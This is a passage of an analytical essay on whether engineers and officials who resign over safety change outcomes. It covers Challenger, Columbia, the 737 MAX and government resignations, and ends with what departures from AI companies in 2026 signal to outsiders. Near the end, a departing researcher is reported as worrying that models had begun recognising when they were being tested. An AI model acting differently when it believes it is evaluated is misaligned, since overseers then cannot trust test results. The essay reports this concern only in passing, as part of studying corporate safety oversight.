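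After losing two thirds of its members and being reconstituted, the panel wrote that current safety was good but that its concerns for the future had "never been greater", because NASA was spending money meant for long-term safety on keeping the shuttle flying. Blomberg told a House subcommittee in April 2002 that this was the strongest concern the panel had voiced in his 15 years with it (*Statement of Richard Blomberg*). His term as the panel's chair had ended a few weeks earlier. By Tabarrok's argument about adverse selection, the panel should have become milder after losing those members.

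The replacements were experienced engineers and managers who, like the people they replaced, did not depend on NASA for a career, which may be why the panel kept its independence. It is hard to be sure, because the March 2002 report also drew on work by the departed members, and Blomberg had stayed on as chair. The turnover also disrupted the panel's work. The new members were only settling in by the end of 2001, and John Stewart, a consultant who studied NASA's workforce, said much of his recent fieldwork went unused.

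The panel worried about budgets, postponed upgrades and ageing equipment, but it did not predict what happened to Columbia. Blomberg told Congress that he was not worried about the next flight or perhaps the one after that.

The panel's second departure was larger and more public. All eleven members and consultants resigned on 23 September 2003, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had just described the panel as "not very often influential", and senators had blamed it for missing danger signs. The chair, Shirley McCarty, said in CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* that members were very frustrated. After the accident they had recommended a crew escape system and more independent safety officers, but NASA had not been receptive. She suggested that the panel had become an obstacle and wanted to step aside.

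Another member, Zygielbaum (2003), told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Arthur I. Zygielbaum* that they had resigned to make room for a body whose authority matched its responsibility. He wanted a full-time board with its own researchers and the final say on safety, perhaps chartered by Congress. Eight weeks after the resignations, NASA (2003) named nine new members under a new charter. But NASA described this as a return to the panel's original concept, and the new panel could still only advise.

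Even the new charter is hard to credit to the resignations, because a NASA spokesman said the agency had already started revising the panel's role in response to Congress. The members may have made the change quicker and less awkward by resigning, but they also dropped work they had begun. The panel had meant to look into incidents in which Russian and American controllers sent the International Space Station conflicting commands, and Zygielbaum said he would have pressed for independent safety oversight of the station if he had stayed.

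### Don Nelson's letter to the president

Don Nelson worked at NASA for 36 years, was on the shuttle's first design team, and retired in 1999. He told Beaumont (2003), in *Nasa chiefs 'repeatedly ignored' safety warnings*, that he had received two reprimands for taking his concerns to NASA's administrator outside the proper channels. He presumably received them while he still worked there, and once retired he no longer risked a third. In the three years after he retired, he wrote letters, published a book at his own expense and set up a website.

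On 25 August 2002 he wrote to President George W. Bush that only the president's intervention could "prevent another catastrophic space shuttle accident". As Reuters (2003) reported, he asked Bush to limit crews to four until the shuttle had an escape pod. Bush never saw the letter. His science adviser, John Marburger, discussed it with NASA officials and replied on 4 December that a moratorium on launches would not be appropriate. Columbia took off six weeks later. After the accident, the president's spokesman defended the handling of the letter, saying technical issues "are best explored by the technical experts" (Fleischer (2003), in *Press Gaggle by Ari Fleischer*).

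Nelson's warning therefore went back to the agency he was complaining about. Much the same happened to Pierson. He wrote to the chief executive, and the matter ended with a lawyer citing Boeing's own data. Concerns raised from outside have this serious weakness, whoever raises them, because the recipient usually can't judge a technical warning without help, and the people best able to judge it are often the ones who have already rejected it.

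Nelson correctly predicted another accident, but not its cause. The mishaps listed in his letter, as Beaumont gives them, include hydrogen leaks, cracked fuel lines and 3,500 wiring defects, but not foam hitting a wing. Experts said an escape pod would not have saved Columbia's crew. A moratorium would have saved them, whatever the reason for it.

A general warning about the shuttle also had a good chance of coming true eventually. Roger Pielke, a policy researcher, had written in September 2002 that losing another shuttle was only a matter of time, but he refused to be treated as a prophet. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *Pessimists are now prophets* that each flight carried a 1% to 2% risk of destruction and that everyone already knew this. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 50 flights is between 40% and 64%. Predicting which flight or which part will fail,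 as Boisjoly nearly did, is much harder.

When Nelson heard about Columbia, he sat in his car and cried. "I felt like I had failed those guys," he said. Pierson told NBC News that he was angry with himself because he could have done more. The earlier calculation includes a term, *m*, for the relief of leaving with clean hands. Nelson and Pierson had left before the accidents and had warned people at the top, but they still talked much like Ebeling, who had stayed.

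### McDonald and Boisjoly after Challenger

McDonald, who had refused to sign the launch recommendation, stayed at Thiokol to lead the redesign of the booster joints. The engineers added a third O-ring, heaters to keep the O-rings warm, and a metal lip to keep each joint from opening under pressure. The shuttle flew again in September 1988, and booster joints caused no accidents in the 110 launches after Challenger.

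McDonald could hardly have done this work from outside. But by 1986 nobody needed persuading that the joint was dangerous, and NASA would have had someone else lead the redesign if he hadn't. His own contribution was therefore the difference between his leadership and a replacement's. His knowledge of the joints and his reputation for resisting pressure suggest he was a good choice, but with independent reviewers watching, the redesign might have gone well without him.

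After he left, Boisjoly made his living as a consultant and expert witness, and lectured on engineering ethics at universities around the country. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. His memos are now standard teaching material for engineers, which might not have happened if he had quietly returned to work on rocket motors. It is hard to say what the teaching has achieved. NASA's engineers almost certainly knew the Challenger story in 2003, and Rocha still did not send his strongest e-mail.

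Comparing the two men is a poor way to judge whether staying was better than leaving, because their circumstances differed. Boisjoly had also wanted to work on the redesign, and he left after Thiokol kept him away from it. McDonald had the protection of members of Congress who were willing to threaten the company's contracts. If Thiokol had treated them alike, both might have stayed.

### Three nuclear engineers who resigned together

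Ewbank, Pierson, Kauderer and Boisjoly each left individually, but three managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, resigned together on 2 February 1976 and told the press they thought nuclear power was too dangerous. Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor testified to Congress that month. They also campaigned for a state ballot measure to restrict nuclear plants, which voters rejected in June by about two to one. Afterwards they set up a consultancy that advised on nuclear safety.

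The measure they supported failed, even though they had a better platform than any of the aerospace engineers. The public could act on their warning by voting, and three resignations at once were harder to dismiss as a personal grievance. They also had ties to Creative Initiative, a local group whose members were campaigning for the measure, so they were leaving one set of colleagues for another.

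They objected to nuclear power itself, which puts them closer to Williams's chemist George than to Boisjoly. Someone who wants to end an industry has no reason to wait for a repair and can expect to find allies outside it. An engineer who wants one seal redesigned would struggle to find a campaign to join.

### How much so few cases can show

People learned about Ewbank, Pierson and Nelson because the craft they had worried about were lost. Charles Bosk, a sociologist who taught a course on disasters, told the Los Angeles Times that engineers at a place like NASA are supposed to argue about risk all the time. Whatever goes wrong, somebody will find a memo that mentioned it. Similarly, in a company with thousands of engineers, a few will have left unhappy in the years before any accident.

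Suppose 20 aircraft programmes each lose five engineers over safety. One aircraft crashes, and reporters trace two of the five people who left that programme. The public then knows of two departures, neither of which prevented the crash. Of the 95 engineers who left the other programmes, some were wrong about the danger. Others may have prompted their managers to fix a real problem by leaving, but with no crash to investigate, reporters had no reason to look for them. Even if a resignation had led to a vital repair in six of the 20 programmes, the known cases would suggest that resigning never works.

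The people who left also differed from those who stayed. Ewbank was about 29 and had little pension to lose. Pierson and Nelson left by retiring, and the NASA panel was a part-time commitment. Most of them could leave without losing much, which gives some support to the material explanations. But these differences make it harder to compare what leavers and stayers achieved. A board of directors' failure to answer a retired manager is little evidence of what would have happened if the only engineer who fully understood a booster joint had walked out during a launch campaign.

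People who leave don't always lose their access to senior managers, since Pierson kept his. Replacements aren't always more docile either, as the safety panel's 2002 report shows. These few cases don't establish how often either happens, or what effect a joint resignation over a specific hazard would have before an accident. No group of engineers at Thiokol, NASA or Boeing is known to have tried that before any of the three disasters.

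## Whether quitting would have changed the outcome

Any claim about what a resignation would have changed before these disasters is an estimate, based on who made each decision, what they knew and how long they had. The answer depends partly on whether the employer could have replaced the engineer in time, whether there was enough time for a resignation to work, whether anyone with the power to stop the decision would have heard about it and believed the warning, and whether others would have joined.

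An engineer who quits to deprive the company of her work will fail if the company can replace her or no longer needs the work. If she quits to warn someone in authority, it hardly matters whether the company replaces her, but that person has to hear the warning and believe it.

The table gives rough judgements of the chance that each step would have saved the people on board. "Very unlikely" means less than 5%, "unlikely" 5% to 25%, "possible" 25% to 50%, and "likely" more than 50%.

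| Period | One engineer resigns | A more promising step | What people know only in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, the night before launch | Unlikely | Telling Aldrich or the launch director that the engineers objected: likely | The joint would fail on this flight |
| Challenger, the previous six months | Very unlikely | Threatening as a group to resign unless NASA set a minimum launch temperature: possible | Cold was the condition to worry about most |
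| Columbia, 16 days in flight | Very unlikely | Pressing the head of engineering for pictures in the first week: unlikely | The foam had made a hole in the wing |
| 737 MAX, the design years | Very unlikely | Refusing to approve MCAS with one sensor and telling the FAA why: possible | MCAS was the feature that would kill people |
| 737 MAX, between the crashes | Very unlikely | Giving regulators Boeing's evidence of slow pilot reactions: possible | The second crash would come within five months |

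### The night before the Challenger launch

McDonald had worked at Thiokol for 26 years and had directed its shuttle booster project since March 1984. He and his boss, Kilminster, took turns representing the company at launches, and it was McDonald's turn for Challenger. When Thiokol reversed its recommendation, NASA asked for a signed copy of the new one. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had expected to have to sign it, as the company's senior man at the launch site, and had said he wouldn't. Kilminster signed it in Utah instead and faxed it to Florida at about 11:45 p.m., half an hour after the teleconference ended.

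Newspapers reported that McDonald's boss had overruled him, but McDonald denied this. He said he chose not to sign because the engineers who understood the problem best should make the recommendation. But Mulloy told the Commission that he didn't know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that it would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness papers. McDonald wasn't sure what the normal procedure was. Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) rightly honours him for refusing to approve the launch, but on either account NASA got the signature it wanted within the hour.

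A resignation that night would have been just as easy to bypass, because the boosters were already on the launch pad and needed no more work from McDonald, Boisjoly or Thompson. Quitting could have helped only by alerting someone who could stop the countdown, and about twelve hours remained to do that.

After the call, McDonald gave Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons to cancel the launch: the cold O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and a storm with 30-foot seas that threatened the survival of the booster recovery ships. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him these weren't really his problems, but they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. McDonald assumed they would mention the O-rings. He testified that he was "absolutely positive" the matter had reached Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA's headquarters, so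 he saw no need to call the two men himself, let alone resign to get their attention.

Several officials later said that the warning would have worked if they had heard it. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that with that information "we wouldn't have launched if it hadn't been 53 degrees". Lucas, the director of the Marshall centre, said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The delay need not have been long, since Marshall's resident manager in Florida expected mornings in the fifties by Thursday, two days after the planned launch. The engineers also had a potential ally at Marshall in Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy. Early that evening, Lovingood had told Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and had suggested alerting Aldrich.

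But these men were testifying after seven people had died, and none of them was likely to say that he would have launched anyway. Aldrich's response to the ice is better evidence. Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, feared that flying ice would damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA knew the company thought it unsafe to launch. At a 9 a.m. meeting, one of them told Aldrich that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich asked three NASA engineering managers, who all recommended going ahead. Ice did not cause the accident, but Aldrich went ahead with the launch after hearing a contractor's concern in time to stop it.

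If McDonald had called Aldrich at midnight, Aldrich would presumably have asked Mulloy about it, and Mulloy would have said that Thiokol recommended launching and had put it in writing. Lucas had much the same conversation at 5 a.m. He learned that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53 °F, saw Kilminster's signed statement, and did not pursue the matter.

Even so, a call to Aldrich would probably have delayed the launch. Rockwell's objection was vague enough that the Commission found it hard to call it a recommendation against launching. Thiokol's engineers had named a minimum launch temperature, and the forecast was more than 20 degrees below it. Aldrich would also have learned that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation in half an hour without any new test results.

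A resignation would have been even harder to mistake for qualified approval. But it would have had to reach Aldrich or Thomas, and anyone who could reach them could have given the warning without resigning. Boisjoly and Thompson, and perhaps Ebeling and Russell, might have resigned with McDonald, but all four were in Utah and would have handed their resignations to managers who had just overruled them.

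The executives' refusal would have mattered most. Boisjoly recalls that Mason asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that nobody answered. Kilminster could sign in place of McDonald, but if Kilminster and Lund had both refused, Mason would have had to overrule his heads of engineering and the booster programme. Hardy had already said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

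### The six months before Challenger

The engineers had more time and more potential allies in the autumn of 1985. Thompson warned in a memo of 22 August, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the O-ring problem had recently become acute. He sent copies to seven colleagues, including Ebeling, Russell and Donald Ketner, who headed the seal task force. Ebeling wrote a desperate memo of his own that year, according to the engineering website Hackaday.

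Suppose that Boisjoly and these four men had told Kilminster in October that they would all resign unless the shuttle stopped flying until Thiokol fixed the joint. Carrying out the threat would have stopped the task force's work on the repair, and Thiokol would have struggled to replace five people who knew the joint so well. But other people built and shipped the boosters, so the flights could have continued for months without the five engineers.

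The engineers would have had a better chance of being heard in October than on the night before the launch. McDonald had briefed NASA's headquarters about the joint on 19 August, using a chart that listed it as the "highest concern". If much of the team behind that briefing had threatened to resign two months later, somebody at headquarters would probably have asked why. Aldrich might still not have found out, because headquarters and Marshall had been discussing the joint without going through his office.

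An official who wanted to check whether the Thiokol engineers were exaggerating would have found in Marshall's files that NASA's own specialist had agreed with them for eight years. The Commission found that the specialist, Marshall engineer Leon Ray, had called it "unacceptable" in 1977 to leave the joint's design unchanged. Ray then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either.

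But those files also show that headquarters had heard about the joint in August and let the shuttle keep flying. The House Committee on Science and Technology, after its own inquiry, blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. If the committee was right, a stronger warning might have led only to another meeting. It is also doubtful that all five would have joined, since even Boisjoly was not yet asking for a halt to flights. A threat meant to ground the shuttle would therefore probably have failed.

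A threat to quit might have done more if it had come with a smaller demand, such as a few technicians and some laboratory time. When NASA asked Boisjoly for numbers the night before the Challenger launch, he had to say that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how well a cold O-ring springs back into shape. With more staff and laboratory time, they might have had those numbers by January.

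They could also have demanded a minimum temperature in NASA's launch rules. McDonald was not aware that Thiokol had ever told NASA the existing rules were inadequate, and Mulloy's complaint that the company was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch would not have applied in October. Thomas testified that he would have expected such a limit to be in the rules, which he used in most cases to decide whether to launch. A group that threatened to resign over this might have had about a one-in-three chance of saving Challenger, but it might well have gotten the limit added without the threat.

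This assumes that they would have made the right demand, but Boisjoly's July memo had not mentioned temperature. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall centre, the Commission found that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. People could have predicted in 1985 that a joint would eventually fail, but nobody could have predicted that it would happen on the coldest launch morning yet, three months away.

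### Columbia's sixteen days

NASA's managers decided not to get pictures of Columbia's wing, and they didn't need anyone's work to carry out that decision. If Rocha had resigned, they would have lost one of the people best able to interpret any pictures they later got.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had known about the hole early in the flight. The shuttle Atlantis was already being prepared for a launch in March, and by working around the clock NASA might have launched it by about 10 February. Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until about 15 February, when they would have run out of the chemical that removed carbon dioxide from the air. The Board thought this rescue would have been difficult but feasible. The other option was for the astronauts to plug the hole with materials they had on board, but NASA considered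 this repair very risky.

To have a realistic chance of saving the crew, NASA had to find out about the damage within about a week of the launch. Rocha asked for pictures on the sixth day, and on the seventh NASA withdrew its request for the military to take them. If he had resigned in protest then, little or no time would have been left.

A resignation could have saved the crew only if several other things had also gone right. As a rough calculation, suppose a resignation had a 10% chance of producing pictures in time, the pictures or a follow-up spacewalk had a 60% chance of revealing the hole, NASA then had an 80% chance of attempting a rescue, and the rescue had a 50% chance of working. The overall chance of saving the crew would have been about 2%. If Rocha had a 30% chance of getting the pictures by going to the head of engineering, the overall chance would have been about 7%.

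The 10% may be too low. The managers could have requested pictures with very little effort, and they might have done so just to calm an engineer who was threatening to leave, or to avoid a newspaper story about why he had left. But even if a resignation had a 50% chance of leading to pictures, the crew's chance of survival would have risen only to 12%, because the rescue was so uncertain.

Ham would have heard about a resignation within hours, but she would have had little reason to find it convincing, since the team had no proof of serious damage and Rocha himself was reassured four days later. His colleagues wanted more data, but they were unlikely to join him and give up their careers for it. Rocha also had easier options, such as sending his e-mail or accepting the offer to try another channel.

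The case for more drastic action depends almost entirely on knowing about the hole. On 22 January, the engineers knew only that foam had hit the wing, and foam had hit many shuttles that came home safely. A manager who sent up Atlantis would also have exposed a second crew to the risk of a foam strike.

### The 737 MAX before the crashes

Boeing had time to fix MCAS after an engineer asked in December 2015 whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The FAA did not certify the aircraft until 15 months later, and the first crash came almost three years after the question. The repair would not have been hard, since Boeing's revised software simply compares the two sensors.

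A lone resignation would have achieved little, because Boeing had thousands of engineers and could easily carry on without one, as it did when Ewbank left. The FAA was unlikely to hear about a resignation and would have had no reason to connect it with a piece of software that few people at the agency understood.

The timing of the question makes quitting look even less useful. In December 2015, a colleague could reasonably have replied that one bad sensor was not enough to activate MCAS, because the system also had a g-force condition. Boeing removed that condition in March 2016, so somebody needed to ask the question again then. An engineer who had resigned over it in December would no longer have been there to ask.

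Refusing to approve the system would have been more likely to change the outcome than quitting. One of Boeing's authorised representatives could have declined to approve a system that depended on one sensor and told the FAA why. Boeing might have found someone else to approve it, as Thiokol did when McDonald wouldn't sign. But the FAA would then have had a specific objection to investigate, and it was more independent of Boeing than Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, was of Thiokol.

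The problem was also partly ignorance, which information can correct. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. He might have reacted differently if someone had told him plainly that one broken sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but he had already turned down synthetic airspeed.

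An engineer willing to resign from Boeing in protest during these years would also have had to choose the right issue. Ewbank, Ludtke and their colleagues were most concerned about airspeed data and cockpit alerts. It became obvious only after the crashes that MCAS was the feature worth resigning over.

### Between the two 737 MAX crashes

In the 132 days between the crashes, an engineer could see the danger without much hindsight. Within two weeks of the first crash, airlines and pilots around the world knew that a false sensor reading could make a 737 MAX dive. Reporters and regulators were already asking about MCAS, so the engineer's influence outside the company (*b* in the earlier inequality) was probably higher than ever.

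The FAA, which had the power to ground the aircraft, already knew about the fault. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the fault occurred. In December its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An engineer who resigned and announced that MCAS was dangerous would have been warning the agency about a risk it had already estimated.

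Some people at Boeing knew about a test in which one of the company's own pilots took about ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which describes the test, reports that the result was described as "catastrophic". The FAA was relying on airline pilots to react quickly and correctly, so evidence that a test pilot had not done so would have undermined its reason for waiting. An engineer could have sent this evidence to the FAA, a foreign regulator or a newspaper without resigning first.

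Regulators grounded the aircraft quickly, but only after a second crash. China acted the day after that crash, and the United States followed two days after China. An agency that tolerated a forecast of 15 crashes might also have tolerated one bad simulator test, so the chance of success was probably below one half, even though the evidence was good and there were four months to use it.

### Refusing, reporting and acting as a group

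Evidence about group resignations is easier to find in government than in aerospace. In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, the law professor Kathleen Clark (2021) identified more than a hundred officials who resigned over disagreements with President Trump during his first term. Of these, 55 had full-time federal jobs, and most of the rest sat on part-time advisory boards. Many resigned together. After Trump's remarks about a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, all 17 members of his arts committee and 12 members of his manufacturing council resigned.

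The two clearest successes Clark cites were threats to resign. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department said they would resign if President Bush renewed a surveillance programme they had concluded was illegal, and he changed the programme. In January 2021 Trump planned to replace the acting attorney general and use the department to overturn the election he had lost, but he dropped the plan when the department's political appointees threatened to resign en masse.

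Actual resignations seem to have had less effect on policy. When six of the 20 members of a presidential council on HIV/AIDS resigned in June 2017, Trump did not change course to win them back, and six months later he dismissed the others. The senior American diplomat in Beijing resigned rather than notify China that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement, and the United States left anyway.

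Officials who privately threaten to resign and then back down have good reason to keep quiet about it, so we can learn little from two famous successes about how often such threats work. In both cases, though, the officials made their threats before the decision took effect, and the threats reached the person making it. The president could not quickly replace so many senior people, and their resignations would have caused a public scandal.

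Thiokol's seal task force had time to threaten resignation in the autumn of 1985, but its members would have been threatening Kilminster, who did not decide whether the shuttle flew, and hardly anyone outside the company had heard of them. Clark thinks a group threat by many high-profile officials may create room to push for change. The nearest equivalent at Thiokol would have been a joint threat by Lund, McDonald and the task force to both NASA and their own company.

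An employee who refuses a task gives up less than one who resigns. In February 2020 four federal prosecutors withdrew from the case of Roger Stone, an ally of Trump, after the Justice Department overruled the sentence they had recommended. Only one of them left the government. Like McDonald, they kept their names off a decision but could not prevent it, because the department had other lawyers. The public did learn from their withdrawal that something was wrong, whereas McDonald's refusal stayed private until after the accident.

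People who stay and keep doing the work may make a bad decision easier to defend. Erica Newland, a Justice Department lawyer, thought she was limiting the damage by narrowing Trump's executive orders until they were lawful. According to Clark, she later concluded that she and her colleagues should have withheld their work, because their edits had made the orders more acceptable to the courts.

Similarly, on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, a NASA tracking record listed the O-ring erosion problem as closed. According to the Commission's hearings, the grounds listed were a Thiokol report on planned improvements to the seals and a company letter explaining why the problem could be closed. Whoever was asked to write that letter could have declined. That probably would not have stopped the launch, but it might have kept the problem open in the records that NASA's managers relied on.

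Going to an outside authority can work better than quitting or complaining again to the same people. A CIA officer worried about Trump's 2019 phone call with Ukraine's president first went to his own agency's lawyers. He then learned that one of the White House lawyers looking into his complaint had helped hide the record of the call. He turned to a congressional aide and then to an inspector general, whose office had a legal process for getting such complaints to Congress. His complaint led to Trump's impeachment.

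Shuttle engineers had no outside regulator, because NASA both bought the boosters and decided whether they were safe, and its outside safety panel could only advise. Boeing's engineers had one, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

The press was the shuttle engineers' best substitute for a regulator. Boisjoly and Ebeling could have talked to NPR anonymously in October 1985, as they did after the disaster. A report that Thiokol's own engineers feared losing a shuttle would have reached Aldrich, Congress and the astronauts within a day. NASA would have replied, truthfully, that it knew about the joint and was working on it, and few reporters could have judged whether that work was enough. If the engineers had instead called at midnight before the launch, reporters would have had no time to check the story.

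The engineers could also have refused as a group. Everyone on Thompson's copy list could have signed a statement in the autumn that they would not support a launch with the O-rings below 53 °F, and sent it to Kilminster, Mulloy and Aldrich. They would have kept their jobs, at least at first, and their places on the January teleconference. Nobody could have thought that only one or two people objected. But Kilminster could still have signed the launch papers without them, and they would have had to agree on 53 °F three months before a freezing forecast gave them a reason to choose a temperature limit.

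## What departures from AI companies can tell outsiders

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint letter and kept their jobs, much as Thiokol's engineers could have done in the autumn of 1985. They called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). They made a request, whereas the engineers would have withheld something Thiokol needed by refusing to support cold launches.

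Since then several people have publicly resigned from Anthropic, and its rival OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers. Both companies build "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems. Outsiders can seldom inspect these models before release, so they may treat departures as evidence of hidden danger. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what people give up by leaving.

### What it costs to leave an AI company

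| | Aerospace engineers | AI company staff | Effect on the price of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay | Pensions that grew over decades | Shares that vest in stages | Dearer before vesting, cheaper afterwards |
| Other employers | Very few for a booster-seal specialist | Rival companies, start-ups and non-profits | Cheaper, unless the objection is to the whole industry |
| Location | Leaving Thiokol usually meant leaving town | Several employers in one city | Cheaper |
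| Promises not to criticise | Mostly informal pressure | Sometimes a written agreement | Dearer for people who want to speak |
| Legal protection | No outside regulator for the shuttle | Some protection for safety staff in California | Slightly cheaper for a few |

Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, while Thiokol's engineers may have had to wait ten years for any pension. But the shares can be worth far more. In February 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $350 billion, according to Business Today (2026), and by September Nolan put its possible stock market value at nearly $2 trillion. At that higher value, $1 million of shares granted at the February price would be worth about $5.7 million, ignoring dilution. If the shares vested evenly over four years, as is common in technology companies, a recruit who left after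 a year would keep $1.4 million and lose $4.3 million. By comparison, the Boeing engineer in the earlier pension example lost about $119,000 by moving at 50 to a company with an identical plan.

The $1.4 million also makes leaving easier, because she could live on it for years while she campaigned or looked for other work, but she first has to be able to sell her shares. Anthropic filed to list its shares on 26 October, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, expects OpenAI to follow next year. The cover of Anthropic's filing, the *S-1*, has a line for money going to existing shareholders, so some of them evidently plan to sell. If a leaver keeps her vested shares, the listing gives her little reason to stay in the job, but it does give her a reason to keep quiet until she has sold them. A Boeing pension had no such effect, because its formula didn't depend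 on Boeing's reputation.

Written agreements can add to the pressure. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), summarises *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and describes companies tying vested shares to such promises. The eight left in different years, so some may have had the old terms in mind. Where such terms still apply, outsiders can't tell from a polite goodbye whether the employee had concerns about the company.

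Employees of AI companies can find other work much more easily than an expert on booster joints could. Huamani (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and California's courts don't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. An employee who distrusts one company can therefore change employers without moving house. That is little help to someone who thinks the whole industry is reckless, because the rivals that would pay best for her skills are doing the same work.

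California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they reasonably believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe or that the developer has breached the act. They can report their concerns to the authorities or to someone senior inside the company. The act probably doesn't protect a researcher who trains models and posts general fears on social media.

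Staff turnover would be a useful check on all this, but the only evidence is an impression. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that "not many people leave". Those who stay may be satisfied, waiting for shares to vest, or convinced that the company would be more dangerous without them. Some have pledged a large part of their shares to charity, so they and the causes they care about would lose money if they left early.

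### How much a resignation should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden safety problem. Then an employee resigns publicly over safety. If *q* is the outsider's starting probability, *r* is the chance of such a resignation when there is a problem and *s* is the chance when there isn't, the new probability is

*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

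The table compares a company that is hard to leave with one that is easy to leave. The probabilities of resignation are invented and cover a single year.

| | Resignation if there is a problem | Resignation if there is none | Probability of a problem after a resignation | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly exit | 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |
| Cheap exit | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |

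Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have a hidden problem. If leaving is hard, ten of those 200 will have a public resignation, and so will eight of the 800 sound companies. Of the 18 companies with a resignation, 56% then have a problem. If leaving is easy, the numbers are 120 and 240, and only a third of the companies with a resignation have a problem. When people leave that readily, a resignation is weaker evidence of a problem.

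Unlike a resignation, silence is more informative when employees can leave easily, and at such a company it is mildly reassuring. When leaving is hard, nobody publicly resigns from 190 troubled companies or from 792 sound ones, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the silence. An outsider looking at Thiokol in December 1985 was in this position. Nobody had publicly resigned over the booster joint, but anyone who took comfort from that would have been badly wrong, because the engineers had many reasons to stay despite their concerns.

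AI companies don't fit neatly in either row, since the job market makes it easy to leave but employees who do so give up unvested shares. They are also large enough that somebody is likely to resign publicly over safety even if nothing is seriously wrong. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance of resigning this way in a given year if nothing is seriously wrong, or 0.3% if something is. Even at the sound company, the chance of at least one such resignation is 95%. Hearing that somebody has resigned should therefore raise the outsider's estimate that something is seriously wrong only from 20% to about 21%.

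A count of resignations would be much more useful. The sound company should lose about three people a year in this way and the troubled one about nine. If nine people resigned, the probability of a problem would rise to about 92%, and if only three did, it would fall below 2%. But these figures assume that everyone decides independently. In practice people copy one another, so nine resignations in a month might reflect the judgement of one person who persuaded eight friends.

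To interpret a resignation, an outsider would need to know how often people at that company resign over safety in an ordinary year. Nobody seems to have that figure. Nolan writes that departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely escaped it. On that basis, a resignation from Anthropic should count for more. But a company that recruits people who already fear AI will probably have more resignations over safety than other companies, however careful it is.

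### Jacob Coxon and others who left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post that *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced that night. He said both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be as careful.

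His stated reasons do not point to a hidden fault. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that models had begun to recognise when researchers were testing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. His resignation therefore does not belong in the calculation above. It is evidence of one well-placed person's judgement of the race, which he stated openly.

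Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that Coxon was not mainly expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost at once, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) by Nate Soares, a critic of the AI companies who writes as So8res. The first lines of Coxon's post accused both companies by name, so Amodei's description was more favorable to Anthropic than the post supports. Outsiders are better off reading a leaver's own words than a former employer's summary of them.

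Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and pointed out that he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could in theory profit from bad publicity for a rival, but he had attacked OpenAI just as publicly and said he was leaving the industry. Axios presumed that most employees who left earlier had done so after their shares vested. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right, since people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

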